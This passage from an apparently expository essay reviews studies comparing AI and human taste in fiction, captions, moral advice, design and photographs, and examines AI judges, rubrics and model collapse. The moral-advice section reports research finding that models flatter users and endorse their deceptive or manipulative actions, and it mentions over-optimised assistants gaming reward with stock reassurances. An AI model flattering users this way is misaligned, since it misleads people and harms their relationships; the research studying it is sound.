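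The writers could take as long as they wanted, but they may not have done their best work. Revista Bula describes later interviews in which one said she had worked under time constraints and treated the task as a paid job. Another said the AI's humour and irony surprised her, but pointed out that she had judged excerpts, not a novel. Imitation is also an odd test for graduates of writing programmes, which have told students since the 1960s to find their own voices.

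The researchers also checked whether the test excerpts had copied the originals and found little overlap. But later work by Ginsburg, Chakrabarty and others, cited in *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), found that fine-tuning can lead models to repeat copyrighted books word for word. Anyone using a fine-tuned model for longer work would need to run the same check on every page.

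Developers have since replaced all three models, and the choice of model mattered a great deal even in 2024. Trained readers chose Claude's prompted excerpts for quality 43% of the time, which is within the margin of error of an even split. The poor results for GPT-4o and Gemini therefore don't show that newer models would also need tuning on an author's books to satisfy trained readers.

### Other blind tests

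The New York Times tested a far larger audience with a quiz published in March 2026. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's, according to the latest version of Chakrabarty and colleagues' paper. The newspaper had an AI choose pieces of strong writing and then write its own version of each.

*AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post about the quiz, objects that Claude chose the human passages its own writing was compared with, and that some of them aren't very good. One would also be familiar to any reader of modern American poetry, so some people may have recognised it. FlowingData (2026) adds that the passages were short and isolated, and predicts that longer ones would favour human writers for now. The 54% is precise because so many readers took part, but a large sample can't correct for how the newspaper got the passages.

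Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University compared three short stories from established literary journals with three similar ones that they generated with ChatGPT. Their three experiments included 2,587 Americans. In the first, 1,682 people each read one story, and on average they rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing. But according to The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine*, participants gave higher ratings when they were told that a person had written the story, whether or not this was true.

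In the other two experiments, 905 people read a human story and an AI story on the same theme and guessed which was which. LiFO's *Έρευνα* reports that about 40% were right in one experiment and 52% in the other, where random guessing would have been right half the time. Familiarity with literature didn't help much, but people with more experience of AI did slightly better.

The study used only six stories, and its model was ChatGPT 4.0, so it doesn't test current AI either. But the effect of the label shows that readers' judgements can depend on more than the words. If people value a story partly because another person meant it, improving the text won't supply that part of its value. Blind tests leave this out because they hide who the author is. In ordinary life, readers usually know or assume who wrote a story, so a developer who wanted to match their judgements would have to decide whether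 to count the preference for human authors as taste or as bias.

### Longer stories by newer models

Russell and colleagues compared published fiction with stories by newer models. They took 10,272 human short stories from a collection of digitised books and had a model infer a writing prompt from each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote stories from the same prompts. The full set of 61,608 stories averaged 4,753 words per story, about ten times the length of Chakrabarty's excerpts.

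The researchers wanted to know whether AI stories are constructed differently from human ones, apart from their wording. They had GPT-5.1 compare the human and AI versions of a small set of stories and turn the differences it found into closed questions, such as how often a story jumps in time. Gemini 3 Flash answered 304 of these questions for every story, and human checkers largely agreed with a sample of its answers. The researchers removed the 47 questions about style and trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on the other 257.

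The classifier scored 93.2% at telling human stories from AI ones, on a measure that weights both equally. The table shows some of the differences.

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices drive the resolution | 69% | 46% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
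| Emotion appears mainly through the body | 81% | 38% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |

A typical AI story follows one line of events, resolves it through the main character's choices and then tells the reader what the events meant. It is much more likely to describe a frightened character's tight chest than to say the character is afraid.

These habits are harder to remove than clichés. Russell and colleagues had Gemini edit 278 of its own stories to remove faults such as stock phrases, purple prose and redundant explanation, using examples of edits by professional writers. The classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. Text from Chakrabarty's fine-tuned models nearly always escaped detection, but each passage was less than two pages long and followed a summary that already determined the events, so the study didn't test choices such as where a story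 should begin or what to leave unresolved. The two studies are therefore compatible. Fine-tuning on books can produce sentences that trained readers like, but it is not yet known whether it also improves the planning of a whole story.

Russell and colleagues also measured how unusual each story's combination of features was. The human version was the most unusual of the six 57.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. The five models' stories clustered together, even though different companies had trained the models. The models still differed in some ways. For example, GPT-5.4 often used gossip to move the plot, and Claude tended to write quiet endings.

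Part of this difference in variety may come from the study's design. The human stories came from many authors, while each model wrote more than 10,000. One person who wrote that many would probably repeat herself too. A model also wrote the prompts from the human stories, and it may have left out whatever was strangest about them.

A story can be unusual without being good, and Russell and colleagues didn't ask readers which stories they preferred. A short story can be excellent with one plot and no flashbacks, and many admired novels have narrators who comment on the theme. The study also didn't compare models before and after tuning, so its results don't show whether raters caused these habits in the models.

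Still, their findings may help explain why Chakrabarty's two groups of readers disagreed. A story with one plot and a clearly stated theme is easy to follow, and general readers often said they chose an excerpt for that reason. Trained readers complained when a narrator told them what to conclude. If these preferences carry over to longer fiction, the habits that please general readers would put off trained ones.

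### Cartoon captions

Whether a joke is funny depends on how people respond to it, and *The New Yorker*'s regular caption contest records many such responses. The magazine prints a cartoon without a caption, readers send in captions, and other people rate them online. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 250 million of these ratings, covering over 2.2 million captions from eight years of contests.

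The researchers used this record to study how well models write captions, including models tuned with reinforcement learning and Direct Preference Optimization. They concluded that both methods have clear limits on this kind of creative task. GPT-4 and Claude also wrote captions that were less funny than those of the best human contestants. The comparison is demanding because each of the best human captions had beaten thousands of others, but a shortage of ratings can hardly explain the result.

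Tuning helped much more with judging captions. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could rank captions as the crowd had. The previous best accuracy was 67%. The researchers raised it to 82.4%, about the level of well-known human experts, by improving the descriptions of the cartoons, using model-written explanations of the jokes and fine-tuning the model on the crowd's preferences. The fine-tuning was very effective, while asking a model to adopt the point of view of a particular kind of person made little difference.

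The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't show exactly how far writing lags behind judging. But they fit the general pattern that recognising good work is easier than producing it. They also show that learning from raters and learning from past data can overlap. The crowd rated captions to choose the winner of a magazine contest, not to train a model, but a model still learned a good deal from those ratings.

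### Moral advice

Moral judgement resembles taste in that people often disagree and no test settles who is right. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with answers from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

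GPT-4o's ratings suggest that the gap has closed in moral advice too, but they came from members of the public, and it isn't obvious who would count as a trained judge of such advice. The ratings show that participants found the advice persuasive, which is some evidence that it was good, but people can also find bad advice persuasive.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Flattering advice left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the advice as better, trusted the model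 more and were more willing to use it again.

Tuning a model on those ratings would train it to give the more harmful advice. OpenAI had the same problem with thumbs-up ratings, but here the researchers also measured how the advice affected people's intentions. Ratings from the other person in the conflict might help, though more ratings from the same users wouldn't.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) came close to doing this by describing moral conflicts to models from each side in turn. In 48% of cases, the models told both sides that they weren't in the wrong. The researchers also found that existing preference datasets reward this kind of flattery. Both users might well rate the advice highly, even though the one at fault got the wrong verdict.

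## Whether AI judges can replace human raters

If users' ratings reward flattery, a developer can stop collecting them and have a model do the rating instead. A model also costs far less than a panel of poets. Developers have used AI feedback in this way since 2022. A model can rate poems by a standard it learned from people, so whether AI feedback shows that models can supply their own standard of taste depends on where each method gets its standard.

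### From written principles to a training signal

Anthropic introduced the best-known method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers. They took a model already trained on human ratings to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They then asked it to criticise and rewrite its answer using one of 16 written principles, picked at random. They repeated this several times, then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

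The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each new prompt. A second model, the judge, read both answers along with a principle and chose between them. The researchers used the probabilities the judge gave the two answers as the label, for example 80% for answer A and 20% for answer B. They trained a reward model on these labels and tuned the assistant with reinforcement learning as usual.

People still did much of the work. The researchers wrote the principles, raters supplied the helpfulness judgements, and crowdworkers compared the finished assistants. The judge had also learned what words like "harmful" mean from human writing. Over-optimisation remained a problem, and overtrained assistants used stock phrases to assure users that they were valued and cared for.

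A principle for poetry might be to choose the more graceful poem. This is compatible with Sibley's view that nobody can state the conditions for gracefulness, because the principle doesn't state any. It relies on the judge to apply the word, which the judge learned to do from how people used it in the training text.

*RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI labels with human ones. The Google researchers had a large model read a forum post and two summaries of it, then choose the better summary. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the order often affects which text a model favours. They then tuned one language model on the AI labels and another on human labels. People preferred summaries from the model tuned on AI labels to those from a model with only supervised fine-tuning 71% of the time. For the model tuned on human labels, the figure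 was 73%. People had no clear preference between the model tuned on AI labels and the one tuned on human labels when they compared the two.

The AI labels matched the human ones about 78% of the time, roughly as often as human raters agree with one another. But a summary of a forum post mainly has to be accurate and complete, so it is easier to judge than poetry. People also wrote the summaries for the fine-tuning stage and judged the results.

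*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used the model being trained as its own judge. The researchers, most of them at Meta, first fine-tuned it on a few thousand human-written answers and on examples of scoring that agreed with human rankings. A separate, fixed model then wrote new prompts. The model being trained answered each prompt four times and scored its answers out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair for Direct Preference Optimization, and the improved model repeated the process.

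After two rounds of self-improvement, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from about 10% to 20%. Its agreement with human rankings of answers also rose slightly, from 78.7% to 81.7%. But GPT-4 was the judge, and the model's answers more than doubled in length, so part of the gain in win rate may have come from writing more. Later research cited in *SynthSentry* (2026) reports that such self-improvement has limits and can reverse.

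### Written rubrics

Developers now often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. If a story meets six of eight equally weighted criteria, its reward is 0.75. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), from Meta, describes how rubrics have spread from grading finished models to supplying the reward during training. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) lists rubrics among the methods for training models on creative writing.

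Rubrics make AI feedback very cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), a Gemini model graded answers to about 320 training prompts, using around seven yes-or-no criteria that experts had prepared for each prompt. Grading for 50 training steps cost about $12, which would buy less than 15 minutes of an expert's time at the bottom of Contra's pay range. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the prompts, then declined. However, the prompts tested instruction following, and experts can list what an instruction requires much more easily than what makes a poem good.

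A model can also write the rubric. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to study an expert's scores for short stories and turn them into a rubric for a weaker model. The weaker model's scores can differ from the expert's, because training depends only on how the stories compare with one another. If the expert is a stronger model rather than a person, someone has to establish that its scores are worth copying.

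According to *Rethinking Rubric Generation*, such rubrics often leave out important qualities, combine several in one criterion, reward the opposite of what people prefer, or count the same quality more than once. A rubric for poetry that listed vivid imagery, striking metaphors and sensory detail would reward an eyeball kick three times. The Meta researchers split broad criteria into narrower ones and removed any that were redundant or rewarded worse answers. Training with their rubrics raised one small model's reward by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubrics. But the reward is a judge's score, so the increase doesn't measure how much more people liked the answers.

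### How often AI judges agree with people

The most favourable results for creative writing come from showing people an AI judge's verdict and asking whether they accept it. In *R2-Write* (2026), three experts reviewed the scores and reasoning of three AI judges and agreed with 89.3% of the judgements on creative writing. This test is lenient because an expert may accept a score of 7 with sensible reasons even if she would have given the story a 5.

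In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had human readers and an AI judge score the same stories independently. They took 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 100 more. Neither the readers nor the judge knew who had written each story. The table shows the average scores out of five for four of the 11 qualities they rated.

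| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | AI judge, human stories | AI judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

The readers saw little difference between the two sets of stories, but the judge scored the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities. It gave every AI story full marks for creativity. A developer couldn't train a model on such scores, because they don't show which of its stories are better.

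The judge also ranked the human stories differently from the readers. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the two rankings scored 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's creativity scores were most closely tied to how detailed a story was, while the readers' scores were tied to qualities such as novelty and surprise. The judge even tended to give higher originality scores to stories whose wording it found easier to predict. But Tutone and colleagues tested only one open-source judge, so others might do better.

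The way people give their verdicts may explain some of the disagreement. *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* found that the scores eight experts gave to single images poorly predicted their own choices when they compared the images directly. The experts also agreed with one another much more when they ranked images than when they scored them. An AI judge can't closely match people's scores if those scores don't match people's own preferences.

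AI judges have done better at comparing pieces of research. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that AI judges agreed with two human annotators 76.7% of the time about which proposal would have more impact, and about 72% of the time about which was more original. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other (58%).

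A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another if it predicts the choice most of them make. If each expert has a 70% chance of choosing the more popular report, two experts agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a judge that always chooses that report agrees with each expert 70% of the time. On this simple model, the judge's 68% agreement is close to the best possible result. But that figure comes from only ten pairs, and its uncertainty range is 54% to 80%.

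### Design and pictures

TasteBench tests whether models can choose the better of two designs. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had three experts judge each of 250 pairs covering images, branding, books and technical design. They then compared the experts' majority choices with those of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

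All five models matched the experts on all 170 pairs about branding, books and technology. The experts were also unanimous on these pairs, which suggests that the pairs were too easy. Wu and colleagues regard taste in these three areas as unmeasured. On the 80 visual pairs, the models matched the experts 84% to 91% of the time. The experts disagreed about only three of these pairs, so even the best model made at least four errors where all three experts agreed.

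Wu and colleagues also found that a program could have done well on their original files without judging quality. The better item came first in 95.6% of pairs, so always choosing the first would have matched the experts about as often as the models did. A program that looked for a telltale word in the filenames would have scored 91.2%. They shuffled the order before testing the models, but someone who reused the original pairs without checking could easily conclude that a model had good taste when it only favored the first item.

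AI judges agree less with experts on harder visual tests. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025) compared 12 models, including GPT-5, with experts at judging chart design. The correlations for three aspects of aesthetics ranged from about 0.18 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. *AUV-Bench* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found moderate agreement with professional designers about user interfaces.

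The models tested in *AUV-Bench* could often tell which of two interfaces the researchers had made worse, but they struggled to say which design principle the worse one broke and where. The best model got the whole diagnosis right only 24.7% of the time. A model that can't identify the flaw may still predict designers' verdicts well, but it can't explain its choices as a good critic can.

### What AI judges value differently

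A judge that makes random mistakes is less of a problem than one with a consistent bias, because tuning can exploit the bias. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, looked for biases in six judges. In simplified form, they assumed that

judge's score = β × people's score + γ × feature

The feature might be an answer's length or creativity. β is how strongly the judge's score tracks people's preferences, and γ is how much the feature changes the score beyond that. If γ is negative, the judge gives the feature less weight than people do.

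The researchers used 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. For creativity and engagement, γ was negative for all six judges, ranging from −0.32 for GPT-4.1 to −1.27 for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. If people like two answers equally but one is a standard deviation higher on creativity and engagement, that answer's odds of winning GPT-4.1's vote are multiplied by exp(−0.32), a reduction of about 27%. For GPT-4.1-nano, the reduction is about 72%.

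The judges also favoured bold text more than Chatbot Arena's users did, and long answers less. The second finding is surprising because developers often worry that AI judges favour length. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) supports that worry, since four judges chose model-written photo critiques over human ones less often when the model's critiques were shorter. Both findings can be true if judges favour length but Chatbot Arena's users favour it even more. Making a judge ignore length would then move it further from those users' preferences.

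Maia Polo and colleagues found no statistically significant differences on technical questions, though they had fewer of these to analyse. Nobody had told the judges to value creativity, and a model supplied the creativity scores, so the results may partly reflect the study's set-up. The researchers also found that 20 to 320 human ratings were enough to correct the judges' scores so that they predicted people's ratings better. This suggests that AI judges can greatly reduce the number of raters a developer needs, but that developers still need some human ratings to correct the judges' scores.

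### Why agreement among models proves little

Several AI judges could replace this human check, but how much more trustworthy they are than one judge depends on how similar their mistakes are. Five judges from different companies could all prefer the same poem because they make the same mistake.

Suppose each of five AI judges agrees with people 70% of the time. If the judges make their mistakes independently, any two agree with each other 58% of the time, and the majority vote matches people 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, they always agree with each other, but the majority vote still matches people only 70% of the time. So high agreement among judges can mean that the extra judges don't improve accuracy.

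Models are likely to share mistakes because they train on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's outputs. Maia Polo and colleagues found that their six judges had similar biases. A judge that scores consistently may still disagree with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. It also cites evidence that a panel of small judges from different model families can match human ratings more closely than one large judge, but someone has to compare a panel's scores with human ratings to know whether it does.

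The most detailed study of agreement among models, *Understanding Machine Taste* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), had models compare songs and music videos by 14 K-pop girl groups. It gave 373 songs to six versions of audio models and 278 videos, without sound, to 28 versions of vision models. Each model compared every pair of songs or videos by the same group five times in each order, and the researchers turned its choices into a ranking.

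They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. It ranged from 0.137 to 0.427 for songs and from 0.470 to 0.769 for videos. W depends partly on the number of judges, but a standard formula converts it into the average correlation between two judges' rankings:

average correlation = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

Here m is the number of judges. The average correlation is between −0.04 and 0.31 for songs, and between 0.45 and 0.76 for videos. The models therefore agreed fairly strongly on videos but little or not at all on songs. For example, one audio model ranked aespa's "Hold On Tight" second among the group's 30 songs, and two others ranked it last.

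Wang and colleagues call these preferences "machine taste", but the models' agreement might come from similar training and a shared list of criteria rather than a standard of their own. All the vision models came from just five families and received the same instructions about what makes a good video. The researchers didn't ask people to rank the videos, but they compared the models' joint rankings for three groups with YouTube views about a week after release. The correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.66, and only the highest, for aespa, remained statistically significant after they allowed for multiple tests. Views also depend on promotion and on how many fans a group already has, so they are weak evidence about which video people think is better.

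### Judging beauty without a body

Mastroianni argued that a computer can't judge well because it lacks the experiences that readers bring to a text. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) tested a related idea by comparing how people and models respond to photographs. Interoception is the sense of what is happening inside one's body, such as a racing heart or a tight stomach.

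An earlier study asked 511 people to rate the beauty of photographs on a nine-point scale, choose the emotions they felt most strongly and mark where in the body they felt something. Each person saw 18 of the 347 photographs. Abe and colleagues later asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash similar questions.

The models' average beauty ratings followed people's closely, apart from being too generous. The best-fitting line was

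models' rating = 0.97 × people's rating + 1.36

so a photograph that people rated 5 would get about 6.2 from the models. The models' average was closer to the human average than a typical person's rating was. It was also closer to an individual's rating than another individual's was, though not as close as the human average. The models had learned what people in general find beautiful, but the study didn't ask them to predict any particular person's taste.

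The emotional associations mostly matched too. People and models both associated beauty with joy and satisfaction, and ugliness with disgust and disappointment. But only the models associated beauty with awe, perhaps because writers on aesthetics often connect the two.

The results for bodily sensations were very different. When people found a photograph more beautiful, they reported more sensation in the upper abdomen, the only part of the body with a significant link to beauty ratings. The models showed no such link in most conditions. They tended to give lower scores for sensations in the hands and feet to photographs they rated as more beautiful.

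The models predicted fairly well how beautiful people in general would find a photograph, even though they got the bodily sensations wrong. This counts against the idea that a judge needs a body to make such predictions. Bodies may still matter to taste, because people's verdicts may depend on what they feel, and the models may have learned those verdicts from what people wrote. If so, the models' predictions would depend indirectly on human bodily feelings. This would fit a model that predicts taste, but it gives no reason to think the model has a standard of its own.

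The study also can't show that the models differ from people because they lack bodies. People clicked on a picture of a body, while the models gave numbers for seven body parts. Abe and colleagues suggest that training may also have made the models less likely to describe sensations. One of the principles Anthropic has published for Claude is to choose the response "least likely to imply that you have a body". A model trained on this principle might report sensations differently from people even if it could predict exactly where people feel beauty.

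### Model collapse

AI feedback replaces human judgements in training, and AI output can also replace the human writing that models learn from. A language model could write a million stories, the next model could train on them, and so on. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the rarer parts of the original data and eventually produce poor, repetitive output. Their work made this problem, called model collapse, widely known. It differs from the loss of variety in preference tuning because it can happen even if nobody prefers common styles to rare ones.

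Suppose one in 100 human poems is a prose poem, and each poem a model writes has the same 1% chance of being one. The model writes 100 poems, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them is a prose poem is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In that case, the next model never sees a prose poem, and in this simple example neither it nor any later model will write one. If the style survives, it could still disappear in the next generation. Real models train on far more text and can combine what they know in new ways, but rare styles are still the most likely to disappear.

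Human data protects against this because it can bring back a lost style. If the developer adds 100 new human poems to each generation's training set, there is a 63% chance that at least one is a prose poem. With only five, the chance is about 5%. This fits the evidence cited in *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) that adding a small, fixed share of real data isn't enough. The paper's own analysis concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations if developers add too little fresh real data.

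Researchers disagree about whether the human data has to be new. Developers can keep the original human text and add each model generation's output to it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that this stops errors from growing without limit in a simple statistical model, but also cites researchers who think it only delays collapse. Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data, so a model could meet that definition without getting steadily worse.

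Model collapse is therefore a good reason for developers to keep human writing in the training data, and perhaps to keep adding more. It isn't a reason to keep paying raters, because new novels and essays would protect against collapse without anyone comparing two outputs. Finding them is difficult because the web now contains so much AI text that is hard to distinguish from human writing.

*SynthSentry* cites a proof that repeatedly training a model on its own output can improve how well it satisfies human preferences, if the developer reliably selects the outputs people prefer. A judge that gives every AI story full marks for creativity, like the one Tutone and colleagues tested, would not filter out the dull ones.

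## Whose taste a model should match

Trained readers and general readers disagreed about the same AI-written excerpts, so a model that pleased one group could disappoint the other. Professionals also disagree with one another, and a person may even disagree with their own earlier rating, so asking only professionals doesn't solve the problem. Measuring the gap between AI and human taste requires deciding whose taste to use and finding out how consistent it is.

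### How far designers disagree

*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) studied designs for phone screens. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 400 screens from 100 written descriptions, and the researchers paired screens made from the same description. Twenty professional designers judged the same 600 pairs, choosing the better screen in each and saying whether it was better or much better than the other. On average, two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time.

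Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so the researchers also report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The designers disagreed 37.6% of the time and chance would produce about 50%, so alpha is 1 − 0.376/0.5, or roughly 0.25.

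Alpha fell to 0.10 when designers also had to agree on how much better the screen was, but this version counts "better" and "much better" as a complete disagreement. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), which reports the same agreement figures, adds a version that gives credit for near misses, where alpha is 0.27. One designer chose the milder options for 6% of pairs and another for 99.5%, so one designer's "much better" may mean no more than another's "better". Developers therefore have a good reason to ignore the strength of preferences, or at least to adjust it for each rater.

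As with the experts who compared research reports, this disagreement limits how well a model can do if it gives everyone the same answer. If designers split about 75 to 25 on every pair, two of them would agree 62.4% of the time, and a model that always chose the more popular screen would match a designer's choice about 75% of the time. If some pairs were closer than others but overall agreement were the same, the limit would be lower.

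A small panel can still find out what most designers prefer. If designers split 75–25 on every pair of screens, the majority of five randomly chosen designers would favour the more popular screen about 90% of the time. But that majority would match the choice of another randomly chosen designer only about 70% of the time.

Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on 106 of the most divisive pairs. Some liked calm screens with few options, while others wanted more information in one view. Some found light, neutral colours trustworthy, and others thought dark or saturated ones looked more premium. They also disagreed about decorative pictures and whether a screen should have one obvious button or offer more controls. Two designers agreed 72% of the time about forms, but only 54% to 57% of the time about login screens and camera apps.

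Peng and colleagues begin their paper with the line "each mind perceives a different beauty", which Hume wrote to describe a view he rejected. He would say that some of the 20 designers might have worse taste than others. But he also accepted that good judges can have differences nobody can settle, and liking dark screens looks like one of these.

### Shared taste or separate camps

People who disagree about which design is better might still agree about particular qualities, such as colour or lettering. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues tested this in *TASTE* (2026) with two panels of five professional designers. Contra recruited the designers, and its chief executive, Ben Huffman, co-wrote the paper. Four image generators each produced a design, such as a poster or logo, for every brief. The designers compared the four designs in pairs, judging one quality at a time, with 80 briefs for each quality.

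The researchers compared the designers' rankings with other people's rankings of sushi, films and photo-style AI images. They report Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table converts tau into the share of pairs put in the same order, which would be 50% by chance.

| What people ranked | Pairs in the same order |
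|---|---|
| Photo-style AI images | 65% |
| Designs, by whether the requested text was right | 61% |
| Films | 61% |
| Designs, by whether the layout followed the brief | 59% |
| Designs, by overall preference | 58% |
| Sushi | 57% |
| Designs, by mood and tone | 57% |
| Designs, by quality of typography | 56% |
| Designs, by colour harmony | 55% |

Designers therefore agreed about designs roughly as much as people agree about food and films. They agreed more about whether a design followed the brief than about whether its colours worked together. They agreed only 61% of the time about whether the text was right, but they had to choose one design even when the text was right in both.

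Zhu and colleagues also looked for camps of designers with different tastes. Suppose one designer ranks three posters A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two designers then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Random rankings by five people would produce a cycle for about 21% of briefs, and the researchers argue that camps would produce more. They found cycles for only 6% to 15% of briefs, and conclude that the designers had no camps, just a weak shared preference plus individual noise.

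The test can't detect every kind of camp. If three designers had exactly the opposite taste to the other two, the three would win every vote and there would be no cycles. In each panel, one designer disagreed with the others more than anyone else did. That designer may have been careless or may have had unusual taste. A single round of rankings doesn't show whether the designer would make the same choices again, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

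None of the nine existing AI judges tested matched the panel's majority on more than 54.3% of pairs. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%. The paper reports 74.1% for a single designer, but this makes the gap look larger than it is, because each designer's own vote counts as part of the majority they are supposed to predict.

The effect of this is large with only five voters. The designers split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. On a 4–1 pair, four of the five designers agree with the majority of their colleagues. On a 3–2 pair, the two in the minority disagree with their colleagues' majority, while each of the other three faces colleagues who are tied 2–2. If a tie counts as half right, a designer matches the majority of the other four

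0.173 + 0.8 × 0.361 + 0.3 × 0.466 = 0.60

or 60% of the time. The trained model had to predict the majority of five designers rather than four, so the comparison isn't exact. But it suggests that the model predicted the panel's taste about as well as another designer would have, even though it was far from perfect.

### Predicting one person's ratings

A model can avoid the problem of people disagreeing by learning just one person's taste. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, tried this at the University of Tokyo with 30 people in their twenties, 25 of them men. Each participant rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps and answered 35 questions from an AI interviewer about their tastes, including what kinds of everyday scenes they found beautiful.

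The researchers kept 45 of each person's ratings for testing and used the other 255 to build a model of that person's taste. They started with a neural network trained on average ratings from many people and adjusted it to fit that person's ratings. They then gave a language model the interview notes and the photographs with the largest prediction errors, and it proposed new features that might explain the ratings. Another model scored how strongly each photograph showed each feature, and a final program learned to combine these scores with the network's prediction.

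The full system's predictions were off by 0.549 points on average, compared with 0.561 for the personalised network alone. The improvement was statistically significant but small. The average error fell more, by 21%, for photographs that participants had given the top score. Without the interview notes, the system's error was 0.552 and its advantage over the network was no longer significant. Abe and colleagues think this shows that the interview was crucial, but a difference of 0.003 points is weak evidence for that.

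Each participant also predicted the ratings of five others, after studying 255 of each person's ratings and a summary of their interview. These human predictions were the least accurate on average, partly because people erred towards the ratings they themselves would have given. Both the full system and the network alone beat the best of the five human predictors for 22 of the 30 participants. The average rating of the other 29 participants did so for only eight, so learning about the individual clearly helped. But the human predictors were strangers with no special training, and a close friend or a picture editor might have done better.

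### Why beating the person proves little

The participants rated the 45 test photographs again more than two weeks after their first ratings. On average, their second ratings differed from their first by more than the system's error. The researchers suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person can later. They also ask whether AI could come to interpret human aesthetic sensibility more deeply than people do.

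The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the retest difference contains two helpings of noise. Suppose someone has a fixed opinion of every photograph, but each rating also varies at random with their mood or attention. Suppose this noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6. A perfect predictor would know the person's opinions exactly but couldn't predict the noise, so it would be wrong by

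0.6 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.48

points on average. When the person rates a photograph twice, both ratings contain noise. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85, which gives an average difference of 0.68. The person in this example knows their own taste perfectly and still does worse than the predictor.

The predictor would do exactly as well as the retest if its own errors about the person's opinions were random and also had a standard deviation of 0.6. A system whose error is smaller than the retest difference may therefore still be wrong about a good deal of a person's taste.

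A fairer test would let the person rate each photograph several times and use the average as their prediction. With the same noise, the average of four earlier ratings would differ from a new one by about 0.54 points, slightly less than the Tokyo system's error. The real noise may differ, and some participants' tastes may have changed between the two sessions. But the example shows that a person can do worse than the system in the researchers' comparison even if they understand their own taste at least as well as the system does.

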